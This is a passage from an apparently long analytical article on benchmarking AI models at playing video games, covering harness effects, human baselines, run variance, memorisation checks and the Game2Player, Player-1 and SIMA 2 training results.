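| *Solaris* | 600 | 681 | 1,137 | 2,093 | 12,326 |
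| *Venture* | 0 | 8 | 20 | 1,513 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o scored higher than Rainbow trained for 250,000 steps in *Freeway* and *Gravitar*, matched it in *Montezuma's Revenge* and scored lower in the other four games. After 25 million steps, Rainbow was ahead in all seven. GPT-4o's 500 points in *Gravitar* are nearly eight times the early Rainbow score but a fifth of the later one. A claim that a model beats a trained agent therefore means little unless the tester states how long the agent trained.

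The human column is not a ceiling either, since the fully trained Rainbow agent beat it in *Freeway* and *Venture*.

Sasso and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often name the goal, such as fetching the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but mistimed the jumps needed to reach it, which they call a "knowing-doing gap". In *Venture*, GPT-4o failed to identify the small pink square it controlled. These results come from a 2024 model given a very sparse prompt and are mainly useful as an early record of how such models played.

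### Programs written for one game

A specialised player can also be ordinary code. For PlayerBench, Jiang and colleagues had AI coding agents write one Python program per game. These programs, called code policies, play in real time without calling a model. For each game, Jiang and colleagues compared the code policy with whichever of four multimodal models did best. The four models were the Flash versions of Gemini 3.8, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4.1.

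The largest gaps were in racing games, where the code made 100.0% progress and the best models 18.2%, and in rhythm games, where the figures were 80.0% and 33.1%. PlayerBench has only two games of each kind, so these averages could change a good deal with different games. The code's full progress in the racing games shows that a player can far exceed the models' scores using the controls while the game runs at full speed. The code did not complete every task, though, as it made 100.0% progress in *Offroaders 2* but had 80.0% success.

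The comparison is much less informative about how well the models decide what to do, because the code policies have several advantages:

- They read positions and other values from the game state. The rules allow only information that a person could see or infer on the screen, so a policy cannot look at face-down cards, but it never misjudges where a car is.
- The coding agents tested and revised each policy on the same tasks, whereas the models played each task once.
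- A policy has up to 600 seconds of play per task, whereas a model has 100 steps.
- GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the policies for 32 of the 50 games, but neither is among the four models that played.

However, the scoring favours the models in seven games that have no accepted policy, because the code gets zero on their 42 tasks. In *Celeste Classic 2*, for example, the models' lead of 9.8% to 0.0% reflects a missing program. *SHIFT 2* did have a program, and the best of the four models still made more progress, 65.4% against 36.5%.

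PlaySmith's programs work from the screen, so they do not have the advantage of reading the game state. Tong and colleagues compared programs written with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to direct play by the same model, in which the game waited while the model examined each screenshot. The programs had higher average scores in all eight games, and their mean normalised score was 0.299, compared with 0.103 for direct play. In *Asteroids*, the programs averaged 2,240 points and direct play averaged 580.

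The same model can thus do better by preparing a program than by choosing each move itself, even when both work from the screen. But the program benefits from recorded play of the game, including practice episodes used to correct it, so its result does not show how well the model plays without preparation. The program's score of 0.299 is still far from the reference player's.

### First-time players and practised players

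Jiang and colleagues tested 15 people on PlayerBench, none of whom had played the games before. The participants read the same task instructions and control guides as the models. Over 302 attempts, they made 69.4% progress and completed 51.8% of the tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol made 62.7% progress and completed 39.0%.

The model was therefore closer to people in partial credit than in finishing tasks. If the results on the 287 tasks were independent, the 12.8-point gap in success rate would be about three standard errors. The gap is less certain than that because most tasks had only one human attempt and one participant played 67 tasks. A different group of 15 people could have scored noticeably higher or lower.

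People and models also played under different conditions, which do not all favour the same side.

| Condition | People | Models | Likely advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Real time | Game pauses for each reply | Models, especially in fast games |
| Budget | Up to 10 minutes per attempt | Up to 100 steps | People, in tasks that need many separate actions |
| Memory between tasks | Can remember earlier tasks in the same game | New prompt for each task | People |
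| Knowledge of the game | First-time players | May have learned from guides during training | Models, in well-known games |

Nobody has measured how large these effects are on PlayerBench, so the 6.7-point gap in progress cannot be attributed to ability alone. Letting people pause the game would be a simple way to measure the effect of time pressure. On the current evidence, matching the participants would show only that a model can do so with unlimited time to think.

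The human scores for GameWorld come from two postgraduate students in computer science. One had not seen the games and made 64.1% progress with 55.3% success. The other had studied the rules and practised the controls, and made 82.6% progress with 77.1% success. Both had the same limit of 100 actions as the models, which removes one mismatch but restricts people in games that need many quick key presses. With only one novice and one practised player, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from practice and how much from other differences between the two students.

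How the best model compares with people now depends on which student is used. In the results Ouyang and colleagues first published, the best model made 41.9% progress, well below both the novice and the expert. GPT-6.1 Sol has since made 71.8% progress and completed 54.1% of the tasks with the same harness. It made more progress than the novice but completed two fewer tasks, and its completion rate is still 23 percentage points below the expert's.

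Jiang and colleagues list only the expert's scores as the human result for GameWorld. They cite the gap between 82.6% there and 69.4% on PlayerBench as evidence that PlayerBench is harder. But the PlayerBench participants were new to the games, so GameWorld's novice, who scored 64.1%, is the closer comparison, and that score suggests PlayerBench is easier. The models' scores are better evidence that PlayerBench is harder, as they average 12.8 points lower there than on GameWorld.

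### Variation between runs and between games

Two runs of the same model can give different scores even when the game starts from the same seed, the number that fixes its random events. Models usually sample their replies with some randomness, and one different action early on can change the rest of the game. AtariBench reduces some of this variation by averaging scores over ten runs, but PlayerBench's main results come from one run per task.

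GPT-6.1 Sol's 3.8-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on PlayerBench comes from one run of each model and could be due to chance. The best available estimate of the noise comes from two agents that Jiang and colleagues trained and ran four times each on PlayerBench, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.4 points of progress. On GameWorld, the same agents had standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.5 points. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points per run, a tester would need about 11 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

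A model's average score across many games can be stable even when its scores on some of them are not. In Ouyang and colleagues' ten repeated runs, most games gave similar results each time, but results for *Hextris*, *Cubefield*, *Wordle* and *World's Hardest Game 2* varied much more, so a single run is particularly weak evidence that a model is good at any of these four.

Repeating runs also cannot show how the results would change with different games. To test this, Varghese and colleagues drew random samples from the 5,630 itch.io games in PlaySuite and ranked the 14 models on each sample.

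| Games in the sample | Median rank correlation with the full set | Samples with the same top model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.846 | 49.0% |
| 200 | 0.937 | 55.5% |
| 500 | 0.969 | 70.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.987 | 87.5% |

Fifty games are enough to tell the stronger models from the weaker ones, but enough to identify the best model only about half the time. Even with 2,000 games, fewer than half of the samples gave the same top three.

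These figures do not apply directly to PlayerBench, although it also has 50 games. The two best models in PlaySuite scored 0.84 and 0.82, so almost any sampling error could reverse their order, whereas a larger lead would remain in a smaller sample. PlayerBench also has several tasks per game and a more exact score. But a narrow lead on 50 games may still depend more on which games the tester picked than on the models.

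### Games the models may already know

Testers have checked in several ways whether models had already encountered the games, and the results suggest that knowing facts about a game is only weakly related to playing it well.

*lmgame-Bench* checked whether models had memorised the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* by asking them to put shuffled frames back in order. A few models did moderately well, but those that ordered the frames better did not reliably play better. This makes it less likely that memory of the level explained the ranking, though other knowledge, such as which enemies Mario can safely jump on, could still have helped.

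The *Ace Attorney* check gives more reason for concern, because models whose output resembled fan transcripts tended to score higher. Remembering the dialogue directly helps a player in a text-heavy game, whereas a player in a platform game still has to time the jumps.

The researchers did not run such checks for *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban*. They argue that these games have so many possible positions that overlap with the training data is negligible. This is a good argument that the models had not memorised positions, but they could still have memorised strategy. For example, a model could have read that a player of *2048* should keep the largest tile in a corner, which also applies to positions nobody has seen before.

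*FlashAdventure* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o's answers to 3 of the 10 questions showed signs of prior exposure to the games, along with invented details, while Claude's answers showed no signs of exposure. Claude still played better, and in one case GPT-4o knew what to do but failed to carry out the action in the game. Ten questions are too few to establish how much either model knew, but the case shows that exposure does not always improve a model's score.

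A more careful design compares well-documented games with similar ones that few people have written about. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested models with 100 factual questions about each of four *Pokémon* games: the official *Red* and *Crystal*, and the fan-made variants *Brown* and *Prism*, which have similar interfaces and terminology. Much of the difference between models on the official games disappeared on the variants, so some of the apparent difference in ability probably came from differences in training data.

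These questions measure knowledge rather than playing ability. Having the same models play both kinds of game would show whether the exposure affects scores, as long as the fan-made games were equally difficult.

PlaySuite uses little-known games, which rules out most published walkthroughs, but models can still use general knowledge, such as that spikes are dangerous or that a character in a platform game usually moves to the right. First-time human players have this knowledge too, so the comparison with people is fairer when models can use it. Varghese and colleagues suggest adding newly released games, which would reduce the chance that a model had seen the game itself, though a new game may still reuse the levels, code or rules of an older one.

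## Comparisons of trained agents with untrained baselines

Researchers who train a model to play games usually compare its scores before and after training. Several of these comparisons show large improvements, but the size of the improvement often depends on test settings unrelated to the training. Part of the improvement can also come from learning to use the harness's controls. A model can improve a great deal and still play worse than the best untrained models, which have also been getting better quickly.

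### What a gain measures

As before, let $Y(m, h)$ be the score of model $m$ with harness $h$. If $m_0$ is the untrained model and $m_1$ is the same model after training, the gain is

$$G = Y(m_1, h) - Y(m_0, h)$$

Training gets the credit for this difference only if both versions started from the same parameters and played the same games with the same harness and budget. If the tester ran the untrained model with harness A and the trained one with harness B, the difference has two parts:

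$$Y(m_1, B) - Y(m_0, A) = \underbrace{Y(m_1, B) - Y(m_0, B)}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{Y(m_0, B) - Y(m_0, A)}_{\text{harness}}$$

Changing the harness alone can raise scores a lot. Moving untrained GLM-5.3-Flash from GameWorld's own harness to PlayerBench's raised its progress by 14.1 points. A developer who tested the untrained model in the first harness and the trained model in the second could have reported that rise as a gain from training, even if the training did nothing.

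A longer step limit can inflate a gain in the same way, because extra steps can raise a run's best progress but never lower it.

### How Game2Player trains an agent

The Game2Player project meets these conditions, and Jiang and colleagues describe it in enough detail to follow the whole process. They set aside the 50 PlayerBench games for testing and recorded 15,700 plays, or 307 hours, in 396 of the remaining 518 games. Code policies, which are programs each written for one game, produced 82% of the recordings, and multimodal models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5, produced the rest.

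The code recordings average 97.9% progress, partly because the researchers kept them only for tasks that a program had completed at least once. The models' recordings average 39.0%, but they include a reason for each action and cover tasks that no program completed.

A code policy presses keys continuously, so the researchers split its log of key presses into separate harness actions, each with a duration. Each training example pairs a prompt, in the format the agent will see when it plays, with the action the recorded player took. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to reply to that prompt with the recorded action.

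Most steps in a recording do little to advance the task. The researchers therefore gave each step a sampling weight:

$$w_t \propto \rho_t \cdot \max(1, c_t)$$

The credit $c_t$ is at least 3, 2 and 1.5 for the last three actions before a clear rise in progress. The penalty $\rho_t$ reduces the weight of unhelpful actions. It is 0.35 from the third repetition onward of an action that brings no progress within five seconds, and 0 for up to three actions just before a failure. Another adjustment keeps games with very long recordings from dominating.

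The weights determine how many copies of each example enter the training set. A step with a weight of 1.5 appears once and has a 50% chance of a second copy. If example $i$ enters the set $n_i$ times and the model gives its recorded reply the probability $q_i$, training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_i n_i \log q_i$$

A jump that clears a gap can therefore count several times as much as another fruitless tap against a wall.

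This produced 1.56 million examples. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and the smaller Qwen3.5-4B on them for one pass. They did not change the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the rest of the network, so any improvement must come from better use of what the encoder already extracts from the screen.

With thinking on, training raised the 9B model's progress on PlayerBench from 14.3% to 31.2% and its success from 5.2% to 15.0%. Both versions used the same harness and step limit, and none of the training recordings came from a PlayerBench game.

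### One training run, several gains

The gain of 16.9 points is for one choice of settings. The table shows others, all from the same two trained models.

| Model and suite | Progress, thinking on | Progress, thinking off | Gain with thinking off, using the trained model's four-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, PlayerBench | 14.3% → 31.2% (+16.9) | 16.2% → 28.6% (+12.4) | +10.2 |
| 4B, PlayerBench | 15.9% → 31.1% (+15.2) | 12.7% → 23.4% (+10.7) | +11.4 |
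| 9B, GameWorld | 30.0% → 53.1% (+23.1) | 28.7% → 33.9% (+5.2) | +7.2 |
| 4B, GameWorld | 26.9% → 49.5% (+22.6) | 27.3% → 34.9% (+7.6) | +6.5 |

For the 9B model on PlayerBench, the gain falls to 12.4 points with thinking off. The trained model's reported run scored somewhat above its four-run average of 26.4%, and using that average lowers the gain further, to 10.2 points. On GameWorld, the reported run scored below its average, so averaging raises the gain.

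Even the smallest PlayerBench figure for the 9B model is well above the noise. The trained model's runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If the untrained model varies as much, the standard error of the 10.2-point gain is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.4^2}{4} + 2.4^2} \approx 2.7$$

and a rough 95% interval runs from 5 to 15 points. The corresponding interval for the 7.2-point gain on GameWorld is about 2 to 13 points. Repeating the untrained model's run would narrow both intervals more than repeating the trained model's again, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the single untrained run.

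For a user who can choose the better setting for each version, the score rises from 16.2% to 31.2%, a gain of 15.0 points. The gain depends on which settings are compared, so a report should name them alongside its headline number.

On GameWorld, thinking had little effect on the untrained models, but it added 19.2 points to the 9B model's score after training. The size of this gain is surprising, since only about 1.4% of the training examples contain any recorded thinking. Perhaps the untrained model could already form useful plans but handled the controls too badly to carry them out. A tester could check this by giving the trained model the untrained model's reasoning and letting it choose only the action.

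The sampling weights account for a smaller share of the gain. When Jiang and colleagues trained the 9B model on the same number of examples without weighting, it made 23.9% progress on PlayerBench with thinking off. That is 7.7 points above the untrained model and 2.5 points below the weighted model's four-run mean. The 2.5-point gap could be due to chance.

### Skill with the controls and skill at the games

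The recorded actions suggest that the 4B model learned to set explicit durations for key presses more often. The trained model did so on 47% of its key presses and the untrained one on 1%, although both had the same instructions and could have used durations from the start.

In *Alfonzo's Bowling Challenge*, the untrained model set a duration on 2 of its 98 key presses. The other 96 were taps of 0.05 seconds, which add up to less than five seconds of steering. The ball destroyed two bricks. The trained model set a duration on 69 of 71 presses, waited on 29 steps to follow the ball, and destroyed 39 of the 40 bricks the task required.

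Much of this improvement may come from the model getting better at using the action format. Before training, it may have correctly identified where the ball should go but not used the kind of key press that would get it there. Improvement of this kind is useful, and timing is part of many games. But a better prompt or a different action space might achieve some of it without training, so it is weaker evidence that the model learned to understand games.

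Other examples look more like skill at the game. In *Kingdom Rush*, where the player builds towers beside a road, the trained 4B model waited for gold when it could not afford the next tower and had built the required four towers by step 56. The untrained model built none, and 11 of its steps were invalid. In the card game *Forward*, the trained model sometimes hovered over a card to read it before moving. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common either kind of learning was.

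With 100,000 training examples, about 6% of the total, both models reached 21.2% progress on PlayerBench with thinking off. The 4B model had by then made 79% of its full gain, and the 9B model 40%. One would expect such a fast early rise if the models first learned how to use the controls, though they could also have picked up simple strategies quickly.

Training on each source of recordings separately gives another hint. All these scores are for progress with thinking off.

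| Training data | 4B: PlayerBench / GameWorld | 9B: PlayerBench / GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% / 27.3% | 16.2% / 28.7% |
| Code policies only | 17.3% / 36.8% | 20.1% / 38.0% |
| Multimodal models only | 25.1% / 35.5% | 25.6% / 35.0% |
| Both | 23.4% / 34.9% | 28.6% / 33.9% |

On PlayerBench, the models' recordings helped far more than the code recordings, even though the models' recordings made up only an eighth of the examples. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the recordings' similarity to the test format, since they include notes and show play from screenshots with the game paused. The code recordings helped slightly more on GameWorld, which the researchers think may be because the key presses in them are precisely timed. Both explanations involve the interface as well as the games. The small differences on GameWorld could also be noise.

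### Controls for interface learning

Four more tests would help separate the two kinds of skill. Each either gives the untrained model some of the help that training may have provided or removes a condition that favours the trained model.

| Control | How to run it | Result that would point to interface learning |
|---|---|---|
| Format-only training | Train a copy on simple exercises, such as moving a square to a mark with one timed key press | The copy makes up most of the gap |
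| Tuned prompt | Improve the untrained model's prompt on separate games, with advice on when to tap and when to hold | The gain shrinks sharply |
| A few examples | Add sample replies with suitable durations to the prompt | The untrained model starts using holds and its score rises |
| Second harness | Test both versions with an action format that the training did not use | The gain disappears |

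Suppose an untrained model makes 14% progress, a copy trained only on the format makes 24%, and the fully trained model makes 31%. Format practice alone would then account for 10 points of the 17-point gain, and practice with real games for the other 7. The split would be approximate, because a model may need to handle the controls before it can benefit from knowing what to do.

A failed prompt would not prove that the model lacked game skill, because an instruction to hold a key for the right length of time does not specify that length. Worked examples can also lower performance, as they did in PlaySuite. The second harness is a demanding test too, because a trained model may keep using the format it was trained on even when it has learned the game.

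In *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an ablation that is close to the format-only control. They had a coding agent generate games in Roblox, a platform for user-made games, and write a scripted teacher for each game that reads hidden game state but plays through keyboard and mouse. They trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B on recordings from different categories of these games, then tested them on three games from OmniGameArena, a suite built in another game engine. Scores run from 0 to 1.

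| Training games | *Monster Shoot* | *Obstacle Run3D* | *Last Stand* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Running and jumping | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 |
| None (random play) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

Every trained copy practised the same reply format, but the copies without combat training scored zero in the shooting game, and the copy with only combat training did little better than random play in the other two games. Knowing the format was therefore not enough to play well. The missing skill may still have been fairly basic, such as turning the camera towards a target and firing, rather than a deeper understanding of the game.

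Skills can also interfere with each other. A copy trained on both dodging and running kept moving forward in *Last Stand* and fell sooner, so it scored 0.427, compared with 0.744 for a copy trained only on dodging.

In VisGym, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations from programs that solve its tasks. Demonstrations that began with exploration consistently improved performance where part of the state was hidden or the effects of actions were unknown. *Matchstick Rotation* is one such task because its scale is unstated. A model that learns to test the controls first could adapt to an unfamiliar control scheme, unlike one that has memorised a single set of durations.

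### Does the training transfer?

A model that has learned only the peculiarities of its training games should not improve on games from elsewhere. GameWorld is a useful check because other researchers built it, and it shares no games, tasks or scoring code with the Game2Player collection. The 9B model improved from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, which is good evidence that it learned something that applies to unfamiliar games.

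However, the result does not separate game skill from interface skill, because Jiang and colleagues ran GameWorld with the same harness that they used to format the training data. They tested six untrained models with both that harness and GameWorld's own, but did not publish a score for either trained model with GameWorld's harness. Such a score would be the most direct test of whether the gain holds when the interface changes. The gain was also much smaller with thinking off, which is another reason for caution.

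Training on one game also does not always transfer to others. Liu and colleagues trained a separate 7B model only on *Minecraft* recordings. It succeeded in 45.9% of *Minecraft* tasks but averaged 0.028 on five OmniGameArena games, about the score expected from random play.

In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to train control skills that many games share. Several of these researchers also worked on GameWorld. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,044 recordings of people playing 172 games, then trained it by reinforcement learning in 16 simple synthetic games that involve aiming, fighting, driving, finding a route or using menus. The table shows how each stage affected results on 300 *Minecraft* tasks and on GameWorld.

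| Stage | *Minecraft* combat success | *Minecraft* harvesting success | GameWorld progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.8% | 4.1% | 29.2% |
| After learning from recordings | 12.5% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 52.3% | 10.4% | 34.5% |

The human recordings included *Minecraft*, but reinforcement learning did not. The gain is much larger in combat, where aiming and timing matter most, than in harvesting. This is what one would expect if practice mainly improved control. GameWorld progress rose by 5.2 points over both stages.

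The agent also learned to combine inputs, such as moving and turning the camera at the same time. During reinforcement learning, the share of its turns with two or more simultaneous inputs rose from 64.7% to 93.2%, although the reward included no bonus for combining inputs.

Learning the controls may matter more for later training than for the immediate score. On a smaller set of 100 *Minecraft* tasks, the agent's success rate was 17.7% after learning only from recordings, 16.7% after only reinforcement learning, and 51.7% after both. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues found that the agent trained without recordings struggled to coordinate the controls. The recordings barely raised the score on their own, but they seem to have made the agent competent enough to benefit from reinforcement learning.

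Practicing on a wider variety of games also helped: with the same total number of episodes, *Minecraft* success reached 39.3% after practice on two synthetic games and 51.7% after practice on all sixteen. The number of games should have made less difference if only practice with the action format mattered, but a wider set of games also gives practice with more kinds of input.

### SIMA 2 and untuned Gemini models

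*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) compares an agent, also called SIMA 2, with an older agent and with untrained models. The agent follows instructions in everyday language, such as "go to the campfire", in three-dimensional games. It starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, and was trained first on human gameplay and then with reinforcement learning. The tests cover games new to the agent and games it trained on, the latter starting from saved positions it had not seen.

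In its training games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1. SIMA 1 learned language from scratch instead of starting from Gemini, so the improvement combines the effects of a stronger starting model, more data and new training methods.

The team also made the tests harder after SIMA 1. Some now limit how many actions the agent may take after finishing a task, and SIMA 2's training data includes examples of staying still at that point. Both agents took the new tests, but this change may favour SIMA 2.

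For a baseline closer to SIMA 2's starting point, the team used the ten training environments to test Gemini models that had not been trained on gameplay. Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. The team had worked hard on prompts that would get these models to write actions in the proper format, so the low scores do not come from a careless first prompt.

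Even so, tuning the prompt for format does not adapt the interface to the model. Named commands in place of raw keys and mouse movements might have helped, for example. Some tasks last only three seconds, so a slow model would also have had little chance if the game kept running while it replied. The SIMA Team concludes that competent play is a distinct ability that training has to enable. The results support this for the 2025 Gemini models with that interface, but they do not show that every later model would need gameplay training.

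SIMA 2 also outperformed SIMA 1 in *Minecraft*, a game outside its training. It completed at least some tasks in 26 of the 50 task types tested, while SIMA 1 did so in 2. In another experiment, SIMA 2 practised in the survival game *ASKA*, which was not in its original training, and improved over successive rounds on a fixed set of tasks. Gemini scored the practice runs and those scores guided the training, so an independent check would be needed to rule out that the agent partly learned to get high scores from Gemini without playing better.

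### When studies use different protocols

Published tables often combine scores from tests with different rules. The Game2Player results list these five progress scores in one column, with notes explaining the differences.

| Agent or model | GameWorld progress | Step limit | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game2Player-9B | 53.1% | 100 | PlayerBench |
| Player-1-9B | 34.5% | 400 | Its own |
| GameScaling-9B-S3 | 23.6% | 100 | Its own, adapted |
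| GPT-5.2 (untrained) | 40.6% | 100 | GameWorld |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (untrained) | 69.2% | 100 | PlayerBench |

The Player-1 score is an average over three attempts per task, while Game2Player made only one. Averaging reduces noise without favouring either agent. Player-1 also had a longer step limit, which favours it, so the limit cannot explain Game2Player's higher score. The harness might explain part of the lead, because a Game2Player action can last up to 10 seconds.

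Comparing each agent with the untrained baseline in its own study gives a different result. Player-1 gained 5.2 points, while Game2Player-9B gained 23.1 with thinking on and 5.2 with thinking off. Player-1's training penalised reasoning of more than 64 tokens, so the thinking-off result is the closer comparison. The advantage of one training method over the other therefore depends heavily on how much the agents may reason.

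Game2Player-9B also did better than Player-1-9B on PlayerBench, making 31.2% progress compared with 19.0%. It had an advantage on this benchmark because it was trained on games from the same collection, with prompts in the same format.

GameScaling-9B-S3, an agent trained on about 1,600 hours of human gameplay, scored 9.6% on PlayerBench, while untrained Qwen3.5-9B scored 14.3%. The two used different prompts and action formats, so the gap does not show that the training made the model worse. GameScaling normally produces actions for 200 milliseconds at a time. If the adapted harness kept that length, its 100 steps covered 20 seconds of play, too little for many tasks.

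The training may also have damaged GameScaling-9B-S3's general abilities. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues found that it answered 0.2% of questions from a 2025 mathematics competition correctly, compared with 60.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. A loss this large could lower scores in puzzle and strategy games, which make up a good part of PlayerBench. Player-1-9B scored 61.7%, so gameplay training does not have to cause such a loss.

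GameScaling does much better in games closer to its training. It averaged 0.361 on the five OmniGameArena games, while the far larger untrained Qwen3.5-397B averaged 0.106. So one low score on browser games is a poor basis for judging the training method.

### Improving a model and beating the best one

To show that training helped a model, a paper needs that model's own score before training, but to show that the trained agent plays better than any untrained model, it needs scores from the strongest untrained models available at the time, each with a harness that suits it.

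On both suites, Game2Player-9B's results support the first claim but not the second. It scored 31.2% on PlayerBench, about half of GPT-6.1 Sol's 62.7%, and 53.1% on GameWorld, 16 points behind GPT-6.1 Terra. This is still a strong result for a model small enough to run cheaply on a developer's own hardware. Game2Player-9B made more progress on GameWorld than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

The second claim can also go out of date within months. Game2Player-9B scores well above GPT-5.2's 40.6% on GameWorld, and a paper that used GPT-5.2 as its frontier baseline could have presented this as a win over the best general-purpose models. That would now be misleading, because GPT-6.1 Terra scores 69.2%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Terra were tested with different harnesses, but GPT-6.1 Sol made 71.8% progress with the same harness as GPT-5.2, so the harness cannot account for the improvement.

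Liu and colleagues' main agent, Script2Play, is a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained on 150 hours of scripted play in Roblox and *Minecraft*. It succeeded in 69.6% of tasks in OpenHA, a *Minecraft* test suite, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier trained agent in the comparison. It scored slightly higher than one current untrained model, Claude Opus 5.5 (68.9%), but lower than two others, GPT-6.1 Sol (74.3%) and Gemini 4 Argon (82.7%).

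On OmniGameArena, Script2Play, a 4B agent, averaged 0.640, while the best untrained model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.473. The comparison included none of the three newer models from the OpenHA test. It therefore shows that a 4B agent can beat strong models of an earlier generation, but not whether it would beat current ones.

The main Script2Play results also include no score for untrained Qwen3.5-4B, so they do not show how much training raised the scores. The gain on OmniGameArena is probably large, since two untrained models from the same family with 30 and 100 times as many parameters averaged only 0.050 and 0.106, but there is no similar evidence for OpenHA.

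Researchers leave out the strongest models partly because of cost. The full Player-1 evaluation allows up to 3.14 million decisions per model, and Ouyang, Wang and colleagues estimate that running it with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $110,000. They mainly compare their agents with other trained agents and open-weight models instead.

A partial comparison would be much cheaper. Their estimate assumes 3,000 input and 100 output tokens per decision, or 3.5 cents at Astra's prices. GameWorld has 170 tasks, so one 100-step attempt at each would cost at most about $600 on the same assumptions. Even one run would show roughly how far the trained agent is from frontier performance.

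An agent's gain over its own starting model stays useful for longer than its ranking against proprietary models. Anyone can still download Qwen3.5-9B and repeat the untrained run, with a better prompt or a different harness if they suspect the original baseline was too weak. The ranking needs a new run each time a stronger proprietary model comes out, and the older models may no longer be available to test.
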